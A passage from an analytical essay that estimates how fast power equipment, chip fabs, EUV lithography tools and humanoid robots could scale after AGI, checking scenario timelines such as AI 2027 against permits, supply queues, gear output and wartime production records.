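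A government could move its own projects to the front of the queue for turbines. This would not increase the number of turbines made, but it could secure enough for a scenario that needs a modest amount of power. The 20 million robots calculated for *AI 2027* would draw about 10 GW, which is roughly five months of GE Vernova's turbine deliveries. Anthropic's figure of 50 GW for AI by 2028 would take about two years of deliveries.

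In 2025, American buyers waited roughly two to three years for large transformers, which change the voltage between power plants, lines and users. Binder's three months is about a tenth of that, so the other nine tenths of the delay is a queue. New factories could clear the queue in a few years, and robots could help, since workers still wind many of the coils by hand. Makers would still have to dry the insulation and test each transformer at high voltage.

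### On-site generation

A data centre with its own generators can start up without a grid connection. xAI did this at Colossus, where it ran gas turbines on trailers because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the Texas projects going ahead have their own power and a customer. One is an off-grid plant that Chevron is building to serve Microsoft.

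These developers avoid the queue for a grid connection but have to queue for turbines instead. Small turbines arrive sooner than large ones, but BloombergNEF notes that aerospace, oil and defence companies compete for the same parts. If every data centre switched to on-site power, the wait for small turbines would grow.

On-site generators also need permits, because they pollute the local air. The county health department in Memphis approved 15 of xAI's turbines in July 2025, about a year after the company began using turbines there. Local residents and civil rights groups opposed the permit. The 122 days therefore measure how fast xAI could install equipment, and are weak evidence of how long a builder would need to get approval first.

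### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the Texas grid and barred new connections until it was complete. He cited electricity prices, reliability and water, as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

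The agency resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, as of 28 November, found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. The grid operator, ERCOT, planned to finish the audit by 10 December. A data centre could therefore have permission to build but not to connect to the grid.

The pause is purely a matter of permission, and the state could lift it at once, but that would not supply the power. Large customers have asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on its grid. Even at the fastest pace of the American gas boom, nearly 60 GW a year, the whole country would need about eight years to build that much generation.

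Much of the 474 GW is probably not real demand. A 2025 state law requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas and prove that they control a site. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed only 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study.

The pause also pushed developers towards on-site power. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) says the order may not cover data centres that run entirely on their own generators, or those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without ERCOT's process. A rule that shortens the grid queue can therefore lengthen the queue for turbines.

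### Assuming the rules away

Scenario writers have a reasonable case for removing permission time from their timelines. Governments write the rules and can change them when the stakes are high. Texas stopped its environmental permits with one letter from the governor and restarted them eight weeks later. Special economic zones let a government relax rules in one area only, and companies can move to wherever approval is fastest.

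*Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that competition between countries would make lasting worldwide restrictions on AI hard to maintain, because so much wealth and military power would be at stake. Its historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial lead. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints and skilled workers left anyway, until the government repealed the bans.

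This supports a weaker claim than most dated scenarios need. According to the review, regulation may delay the economic effects of AI but is unlikely to hold growth to historical rates for several decades. A two-year delay would matter little over that period, but it would make a forecast about the twelve months after AGI wrong. England's bans also tried to stop technology from leaving the country, which is harder to enforce than a county's refusal of a power plant, because a plant can't be built in secret.

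Removing a rule also removes the protection it provides. A grid study checks whether a new plant or data centre would overload the lines, and a careful builder would do one even if it weren't required. A scenario that drops the study to save time should allow for more blackouts, which would also stop the robots. Other people can also end up paying. Tom's Hardware notes that data centres that rely less on the public grid may leave other customers to pay more of the cost of upgrading it.

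Consent may become harder to get as building speeds up. Texas had the fastest-growing data-centre market in the country when it paused environmental permits for data centres, and voters from both parties had fought projects there. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Many issues decide an election, but both candidates had backed a pause.

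The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that in Texas, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed by early December to publish their own figures on energy, water and noise.

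A scenario may assume that a government waives its permit rules, but it should state which government, where and from what date. The tester can then calculate the timeline with current permit times and again without them. If the scenario meets its date only without them, the claim depends on the waiver. The zones in *AI 2027* meet this standard for permits, but their builders would still have to wait for turbines and transformers.

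### Signs that a delay is in the wrong class

- The delay grows when orders rise, although the product hasn't changed. It is a queue, even if suppliers call it production time.
- A buyer can shorten it by paying more or taking over another customer's order. This too is a queue, and the other customer now waits longer.
- It is just as long in places with few rules, or in an emergency when the government has waived them. Permission is not the cause.
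- Engineers spend the "permit" time measuring or testing something. Part of it is physical work that would remain without the permit.
- Suppliers add assembly lines and the wait hardly changes. The shortage has moved to an earlier stage, as it has with turbine blades.
- A "build time" comes from an average project. Crews on such projects often stand idle waiting for parts or inspections, so the figure probably includes some queueing.
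- A record build started with an existing building or with equipment already in stock. It understates the physical work for anyone starting from nothing.

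## How fast chip production can grow

AGI runs on chips, and so do the robots and factories it would direct. The most advanced chips have a longer supply chain than gas turbines, and every producer of them needs a machine that only one company makes. Industry could therefore double every year only if chip output kept up or the economy managed with less computing per unit of work.

### From a bare site to working chips

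Chipmakers build circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, in factories known as fabs. Opening a new fab takes four steps:

1. Build the shell and clean room. Crews lay foundations that damp vibration, then fit out a hall whose air filters remove the dust that would ruin a circuit.
2. Install the tools. Technicians connect each machine to power, water, gases and exhaust, then calibrate it.
3. Qualify the process. Engineers run test wafers through roughly a thousand steps and adjust the tools until the chips meet their specification. They also run sample chips hot for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to check that they last.
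4. Raise the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

According to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the engineering firm Exyte, reported in Semiconductor Digest, a large fab costs over $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building, and has 40,000 square metres of clean room and 2,000 tools. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Over 20 months, that is about 9,000 people working 200 hours a month, or 2,400 robots working around the clock at human speed. Robots could supply that much labour early in an industrial explosion, but they would still have to do the steps in order.

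Yield can matter as much as the number of fabs. In the simplest model, the share of working chips is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, fewer than 2% of the chips work, and with 0.1 defects, 45% do. Designers soften this by adding spare circuits, so a chip with one defect often still sells.

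A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. An engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to see the effect on finished chips, so a year allows only about four such experiments in sequence. AI could run more experiments in parallel and replace some with simulation. Fabs can also rush priority wafers through in roughly half the time, because part of the three months is spent queuing between tools.

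### Construction times by country

About 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or nearly two years, to go from the start of construction to production, according to VerWey (2021), *No Permits, No Fabs*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
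| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average time to build a new chip factory in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, while Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642. These figures exclude time spent on permits and design. They also exclude expansions of existing sites, which companies such as TSMC and Samsung often prefer.

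Blaschitz's total for the United States is 38 months, from permitting and design to the first wafers. A very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* gives 12 to 18 months for permits on larger American projects, which would account for most of the gap. But permits can't explain all of it, because VerWey's averages exclude them and still show the United States taking nine months longer than Taiwan in the 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds that American crews don't build around the clock, and Blaschitz stresses the experience of Taiwan's contractors. Robot crews working from a detailed digital model of the fab could greatly reduce both disadvantages.

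TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021. TrendForce reported that the plant was running a year late, but volume production started in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began. TSMC plans to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2027. Intel's Ohio fab slipped from 2025 to the end of 2026, according to TrendForce, and Intel has since moved it to 2030 or later. Weak demand and a shortage of money explain much of Intel's delay, so the delay is poor evidence of how long a fab takes to build.

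### Lithography and its single supplier

Lithography tools print each layer of a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, called immersion tools, sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors. EUV tools produce the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

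The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV tools, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The mirrors in these tools also come from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, in which ASML owns a 24.9% stake. Zeiss has to polish them until the remaining bumps are smaller than an atom.

In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV tools and 130 DUV immersion tools. It planned to add 30% to both in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 EUV tools and 220 immersion tools. These increases fit in existing buildings, according to a transcript of the company's call with analysts, StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

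By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that the two planned increases would not meet demand, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, but ASML was holding off, partly to keep early buyers from taking every slot. Chipmaking equipment typically takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September.

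More money and labour could probably speed this up somewhat. Sterling reports in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* that JPMorgan analysts, after meeting ASML's finance chief in September, wrote that assembly speed was limiting EUV output, not the supply of parts. AI and robots might shorten assembly, but Zeiss's mirrors could well then become the next limit, because no second supplier could take over part of the work. ASML sold 26 EUV tools in 2019 and 53 in 2023, so its fastest doubling at any substantial scale took about four years.

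### Memory and packaging

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic (the most finely made processors), according to Epoch AI. AI companies could therefore expand by outbidding phone and computer makers for logic wafers. Using all of these wafers instead of 12% would increase the supply of logic for AI about eightfold, or three doublings, without a new logic fab. Almost no packaging or HBM capacity was left to divert in this way, although memory makers can convert lines that make ordinary memory. Phone buyers are already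 affected. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives the example of Xiaomi cutting phone production by half.

Memory accounts for a large share of the wafers. By Kandek's figures, one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. New memory fabs will open slowly. The Korea Times reports that SK hynix aims to start production at its first fab in Yongin in October 2027. Samsung was due to break ground on its own Yongin fab in October 2026 and plans to open it in 2029, and local authorities hope for mass production at another Korean site in 2030.

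Environmental reviews and local opposition have also delayed Micron's memory fab in New York, an SK hynix plant in Indiana and Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*.

Analysts disagree about which shortage matters most now. Patel called clean rooms the biggest bottleneck of 2026 and 2027, Longport reports, and expects ASML to become the main constraint by 2030. The energy consultancy Enverus considers packaging the main near-term limit. Packaging tools are much simpler than EUV tools, so a packaging shortage should clear sooner.

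Patel's and Enverus's forecasts for 2030 also differ widely. Patel's figures imply that about 700 EUV tools could make about 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Enverus expects 25 GW, with a range of 18 to 35, and assumes that AI chips will take about 30% of the world's EUV work. Applying that share to Patel's figure gives 60 GW, so the assumption explains only part of the gap. Packaging limits may explain some of the rest.

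### What doubling leading-edge output would take

Kandek counts about 300 EUV tools in use in March 2026, so there should be about 350 by the end of the year. The table shows how fast that stock would grow under ASML's plans. The rows for 2029 and 2030 assume two more 30% increases, which ASML hasn't announced.

| Year | EUV tools shipped | In use at year end | Relative to end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
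| 2027 | 85 | 435 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 110 | 545 | 1.6 |
| 2029 | 143 | 688 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 186 | 874 | 2.5 |

The number of tools would double around January 2030. Capacity might double earlier, because new tools print more wafers per hour than old ones. If each new tool did the work of 1.3 existing ones, 270 would be enough to double capacity, and ASML would ship the last one in mid-2029. Installing and qualifying the tools, processing the wafers and packaging the chips would add 9 to 12 months. Finished output would therefore double between mid-2030 and early 2031, roughly four years after the order.

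The fabs are the easier part. Kandek's figures imply that an EUV tool prints about 570,000 layers a year. According to Live in the Future, a wafer needs about 19 EUV layers on the cheaper version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month would use about 12 tools. A doubling would then take roughly 30 such fabs, if memory plants have about as many tools each. At Exyte's figures, the 30 fabs would cost over $600 billion and take about a billion hours of work. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry expected to start building 18 fabs in 2025, so 30 over a few years is within its experience, though many of the 18 are smaller or make older kinds of chips.

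A single new fab could open sooner. Twelve tools ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive in the second half of 2028, and a building constructed as quickly as fabs in Taiwan would be ready by about August of that year. The fab would then produce working chips during 2029. Most of the leading-edge chips available to the AGI in *AI 2027* in 2028 and 2029 would therefore have to come from tools that customers have already ordered.

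Doubling the stock of EUV tools every year would take 350 new tools in 2027, 700 in 2028 and 1,400 in 2029, about seven times what is possible over those three years on the table's figures. Doubling leading-edge capacity every year from now on would be faster than any precedent.

### Whether chips would hold back yearly doubling

In Binder's model, an automated economy doubles in about a year. One reader objected that leading-edge chips might be the main limit on doubling the world's machines and buildings that fast. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Companies can also make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry ahead of need.

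If the economy doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years from order to output, its owners have to order enough capacity for an economy eight times larger than today's. If chip plants would take up 2% of all investment when built instantly, the three-year delay would raise their share to about 14%. That is expensive, but an economy could afford it, so the second point holds once fast growth is under way.

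It doesn't hold for the first few years, because nobody placed the larger orders three years earlier. The 350 EUV tools needed for a doubling would probably cost less than $100 billion, a tiny part of the world's yearly investment, but extra money can't buy a tool before ASML has assembled it. The reader doubted that spending could overcome the difficulty of expanding so complex an industry so much, and suggested that chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder, whose calculation assumes an economy already arranged for growth, acknowledged not having studied chips in detail. The national accounts could also hide a chip shortage within the figures for a larger industry.

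The answer depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Like Forethought, Binder puts a human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. A server with eight current AI chips does about 3 × 10¹⁶ and draws 12 kilowatts. Running around the clock, it could replace about 130 full-time workers. This table applies those figures to the roughly 165 million workers in the United States and 3.6 billion in the world.

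| Operations a second to match a brain | Power of chips to replace US workers | To replace the world's workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1.5 GW | 33 GW |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 GW | 330 GW |
| 10¹⁶ | 150 GW | 3,300 GW |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,500 GW | 33,000 GW |

At the central estimate, Enverus's figure of 25 GW for 2030 would be enough to cover the whole American workforce in less than a year. The 20 million robots calculated for the end of 2029 in *AI 2027* would need about 8 GW of chips if each had the computing power of one brain all day, so the supply of chips would not delay them either.

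The reader's guess about the fourth doubling also fits these numbers. An automated economy that started at 15 GW would need 240 GW after four doublings, so the fourth alone would require 120 GW of new chips in a year. That is nearly five times Enverus's forecast for 2030 and more than half of Patel's theoretical maximum. If matching a brain took 10¹⁶ operations, chips would limit growth from the start.

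Three kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling the dispute:

- How many robots or AI workers a gigawatt of chips can run, measured in real factories and offices. A tenfold error here moves the shortage by more than three doublings.
- How many EUV tools ASML ships in 2028 and 2029. In March 2026, Kandek's notes had it reaching a little over 100 a year by 2030. By July ASML was studying about 110 for 2028, which suggests that demand can pull capacity forward by a year or two. Shipments well above 110 in 2028 would support Binder, and shipments stuck near that figure despite full order books would support the critics.
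- Whether the next fabs in Yongin and Arizona open on schedule and how quickly their yields rise.

### Older chips and better software

Another reader of Binder's series pointed out that EUV lithography may be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chips is not. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was made without EUV. It has almost the same area as the H100 of 2022, but does about a third as many operations per second and uses nearly twice as much energy per operation. An economy could therefore use chips like the A100 instead, but for the same computing power it would need about three times as many processor wafers and a much larger power supply. Most of the quick gain would come from converting existing fabs, because new ones would also need DUV immersion tools, and ASML, which makes most of them, plans to increase their output by the same 30% a year.

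romeo's scenario uses another way round ASML. China develops its own immersion tools in the late 2020s and its own EUV tools between 2030 and 2032, then uses robots to expand chip production faster than the United States can. romeo estimates that ASML spent about $30 billion and 300,000 employee-years on research and development from 2000 to 2024. AGI could supply most of that thinking cheaply, but engineers would still have to build and test each generation of machines. romeo has since come to expect Chinese lithography to take longer, and now gives the scenario's dates only about a 30% chance of being late enough.

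Under ASML's plans, the number of EUV tools grows by about 25% a year. Total computing work could still double annually if better software, which needs no new factories, and better chip design together raised the work done per tool by 60% a year. Binder expects the cost of running AI at a given level of ability to keep falling quickly, and argues that even a thousandfold shortfall against the brain would not slow growth for long. At 60% a year, though, closing a thousandfold gap would take almost 15 years, and the same gains could not also make up for the shortage of tools.

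## How fast robot production can grow

Even with enough chips, factories would still have to make the robots' bodies, and Denain and Rivière have estimated how fast they could do that. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, that demand is close to unlimited, and that money is not a constraint. People still run the whole expansion, and the estimate leaves out robots that help build more robots.

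### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière give that projection little weight and trust the quadruped trend more, because customers buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work. Growth can also stall, as it did for robotic arms, whose output stayed flat for a long time until Chinese factories began buying them in large numbers in the 2010s.

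Humanoid output was still growing fast in 2026, but the highest count is more than 50% above the lowest. For the first six months, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Definitions may explain part of the gap. Agibot, the largest maker, includes robots with a human torso on wheels, and its rival Unitree objects that these aren't humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

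Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 robots for the whole year, about three times its 2025 figure. At that rate the number doubles about every seven months, which is already slower than the trend in the table. Only 12.8% of the robots Counterpoint counted went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, while a third went to entertainment. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that Smart Analytics puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two estimates may well agree, because Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding visitors, manufacturing and logistics also add up to 70%.

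### What a jump in demand does to growth

To estimate how fast output could grow after the leap, Denain and Rivière collected cases where a shock forced makers of complicated goods to expand. They compared the yearly growth factor of output before and after each shock. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
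| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The estimated speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 comes from the most comparable cases. Rubber is a poor match because the industry started from almost nothing, and it still needed four years.

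Suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and its doubling time has slowed to nine months. Output would then be growing 2.5-fold a year, and the speed-up would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be between 9 and 34 million a year, close to Denain and Rivière's range of 10 to 30 million.

### American aircraft, 1940 to 1944

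The aircraft programme's monthly records also show how long output took to respond. On 16 May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, roughly as many as American industry had made in its history, according to *how to build 300 000 airplanes in five years*. The yearly figures here come from official Army Air Forces statistics in ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*.

| Year | Military aircraft | Growth factor | Fighters | Growth factor |
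|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 1,689 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 4,421 | 2.6 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 10,780 | 2.4 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 24,005 | 2.2 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 38,895 | 1.6 |

Factories delivered 450 aircraft in May 1940, the month of Roosevelt's speech, and 548 four months later. Deliveries first reached a rate of 50,000 a year in August 1942, 27 months after the speech, and peaked at 9,086 a month in March 1944. Tonnage grew faster than the number of aircraft because trainers, which are relatively light, fell from 45% of the aircraft in 1940 to 8% in 1944.

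Fighter output grew by a factor of 2.2 a year on average over the four years, and by 2.6 in its best year. Denain and Rivière's figure of 2.8 probably starts from an earlier year. If they had used 2.2, the speed-up for fighters would be about 1.75, and the top of their range for humanoids would drop from over 30 million to about 17 million.

Slow ordering caused part of the delay. In *Learning by Necessity*, a study of wartime aircraft plants, Ilzetzki (2023) notes that government purchases took off only after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. But individual plants were also slow to increase output. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and delivered 24 aircraft in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944.

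Willow Run was one of many new aircraft plants. The government paid for most of them and hired companies to run them. General Motors instead converted some of its car plants, starting in early 1942. Its plant in Linden, New Jersey, delivered 23 fighters that year, 1,437 in 1943 and 3,130 in 1944. Conversion seems to have saved most of a year, but it still took about a year to produce many aircraft.

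Ilzetzki's findings on American aircraft production in the Second World War are a reason not to treat present capacity as a ceiling. In 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States couldn't meet Roosevelt's target for aircraft, but in 1944 it made almost twice that number. Productivity in the average plant rose by a third of a per cent for every 1% rise in demand, and it rose most in plants that were already near full capacity. Managers switched from building planes largely by hand to using assembly lines, and they passed work to outside suppliers.

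### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Converting a car plant saves little time there, but it is faster in the West, where a new factory takes two years or more and an American car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months.

One estimate of the floor space needed to make robots is based on RoboFab, the humanoid factory of the American company Agility Robotics. RoboFab covers about 6,500 square metres and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. At 60% of that target, it would make about one humanoid per square metre a year, similar to the rate at which car factories make cars. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take ten square kilometres of floor space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take some 40,000 workers,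 and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate depends on RoboFab greatly increasing its output, which is now only 150 to 500 robots a year.

Parts are a tighter limit than floor space. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number used in one humanoid. They assumed every part would go to humanoids, although other industries use them too.

| Component | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
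|---|---|
| Planetary gears | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gears | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors, precise position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The gears in the first three rows are precision reducers, which sit between a motor and a joint and turn the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Factories make about 3 million suitable planetary gears and 2 million cycloidal gears a year. Each humanoid needs six planetary gears, mainly for joints that carry weight, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal gears. The supply of either type therefore limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

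The ceiling applies to a robot with simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied those hands, the number of gears per robot could triple or more. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would matter much at first, since warehouse work doesn't need such hands and software has often made up for crude ones. Gears are much easier to make than chips, because the work needs no clean rooms and allows errors of micrometres instead of nanometres.

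On current plans, gear output is projected to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. After a demand shock, it could grow an estimated 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### The ranges for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the factory and gear estimates into yearly output rates for the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck or a very large expansion |
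|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Smart Analytics forecasts 500,000 humanoids in 2030, a third of the lowest figure in the table. Market forecasters have no reason to assume a sudden leap in ability, so this forecast doesn't conflict with the table's figures.

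One participant in Asterisk's discussion estimated that going from a working prototype to at least 100 million robots would take 10 to 20 years, comparing them to self-driving taxis, which already work but still need years to spread. If humanoid output reaches 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, the world passes 100 million humanoids in early 2034, about six years after the shock. If output instead grows 30% a year, it takes until 2036. The 10-year estimate therefore fits ordinary growth after the first surge, while the 20-year estimate requires a much weaker surge.

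### Converting the world's car factories

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* reaches a much higher estimate, based on the weight of cars produced. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes at 1.5 tonnes each. If converted car factories produced half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and suggests production might reach that rate in under five years.

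Without the car factories, Todd expects a much slower rise. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

One reader replied that factories rarely limit production. Car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and a single missing part can stop them. The reader also argued that a robot with 240 moving joints is more like a surgical robot or a chipmaking tool than a car, that each robot would need lengthy calibration, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. A robot with 240 joints would be far more dexterous than today's humanoids, so 20 years probably overstates the wait for a simple warehouse robot.

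The point about suppliers holds up better against Denain and Rivière's figures. A billion humanoids a year would need 2,000 times the planetary gears that factories now make and, with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery each, the world's entire present battery output. If a humanoid takes up as much factory floor space as a car does, all the world's car factories together could make about 80 million a year. That is a tenth of Todd's figure, but five times Denain and Rivière's most optimistic figure for 2030.

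### Working hours and lifetimes

Production figures overstate the labour robots supply if they spend much of the day charging or break early. Boston Dynamics' Atlas and 1X's NEO both run for about four hours on a battery, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. If charging takes two hours, such a robot can work 16 hours a day, twice a human shift, and swapping batteries would recover most of the eight hours spent charging.

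There is less evidence on reliability. Todd's cost estimate assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours. In an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 parts over a total of about 1,250 hours, less than a twentieth of the working life Todd assumes for one robot.

Short lifetimes reduce the number of working robots less during rapid growth, when most robots are new, than after growth slows. If robots in *AI 2027* lasted only a year, about 17 million would be working at the end of 2029 instead of the 20 million calculated earlier. If production held steady at 12 million robots a year, factories could keep 36 million in service if each lasted three years, but only 12 million if each lasted one.

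### A million a month by mid-2028

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, or 12 million a year. If all of them were humanoids, this would already exceed Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the end of 2030. Without a demand shock, their trend gives about 26,000 humanoids a month in mid-2028.

The claim is easier to meet than that, because the million machines a month also include autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment. If gear output doubles by 2028, it could supply at most about 80,000 humanoids a month, so more than nine in ten of the machines would have to be something else. Cars don't need precision gears, but if most of the million were cars, building them would take nearly all of America's car plants. In the scenario, OpenBrain converts only a tenth of those plants.

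The date is also too early. OpenBrain starts converting car factories in February 2028, and the quickest American conversions take six months, so the first lines would open in August. The race ending allows until the end of 2028, which leaves time for conversions but little for the gear suppliers to expand.

At the rate of the fastest wartime growth in fighter production, going from 200,000 humanoids a year to 12 million would take about four and a quarter years. Doing it in the twelve months of 2028 would require growth just over four times as fast, and doing it by the middle of that year more than eight times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that factories convert about five times faster than they did in the war. On that assumption, only the race ending's date passes the rate test.

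Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion. Either date can hold with a large share of humanoids only if that changes and AI does more than manage the expansion well. In the slowdown ending, human workers still install the equipment in May 2028, while AIs watch them through cameras and tell them what to do. Other AIs telephone every supplier to track parts. That would prevent many mistakes and delays, but Ilzetzki estimates that a doubling of demand raised wartime productivity by only about a quarter.

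AI would also have to bring new gear factories to full output within months, or design robots that need far fewer precision gears. The ceiling of 500,000 comes from the gears in the thighs and elbows and already assumes simple hands, so software that lets robots manage with simple hands would not raise it. Replacing those gears would take stronger motors or a different kind of joint, which engineers would have to build and test.

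American zones would have a harder start than Chinese ones. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). In late July, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds and of related components (An ninh Thủ đô). Japanese companies also make precision gears, but American builders would have fewer suppliers without the Chinese ones.

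Denain and Rivière's plausible range for output at the end of 2030 is 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, if people stay in charge throughout. If output then doubled every year, it would reach a million a month between early 2031 and early 2032.

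## How fast an automated industry could double

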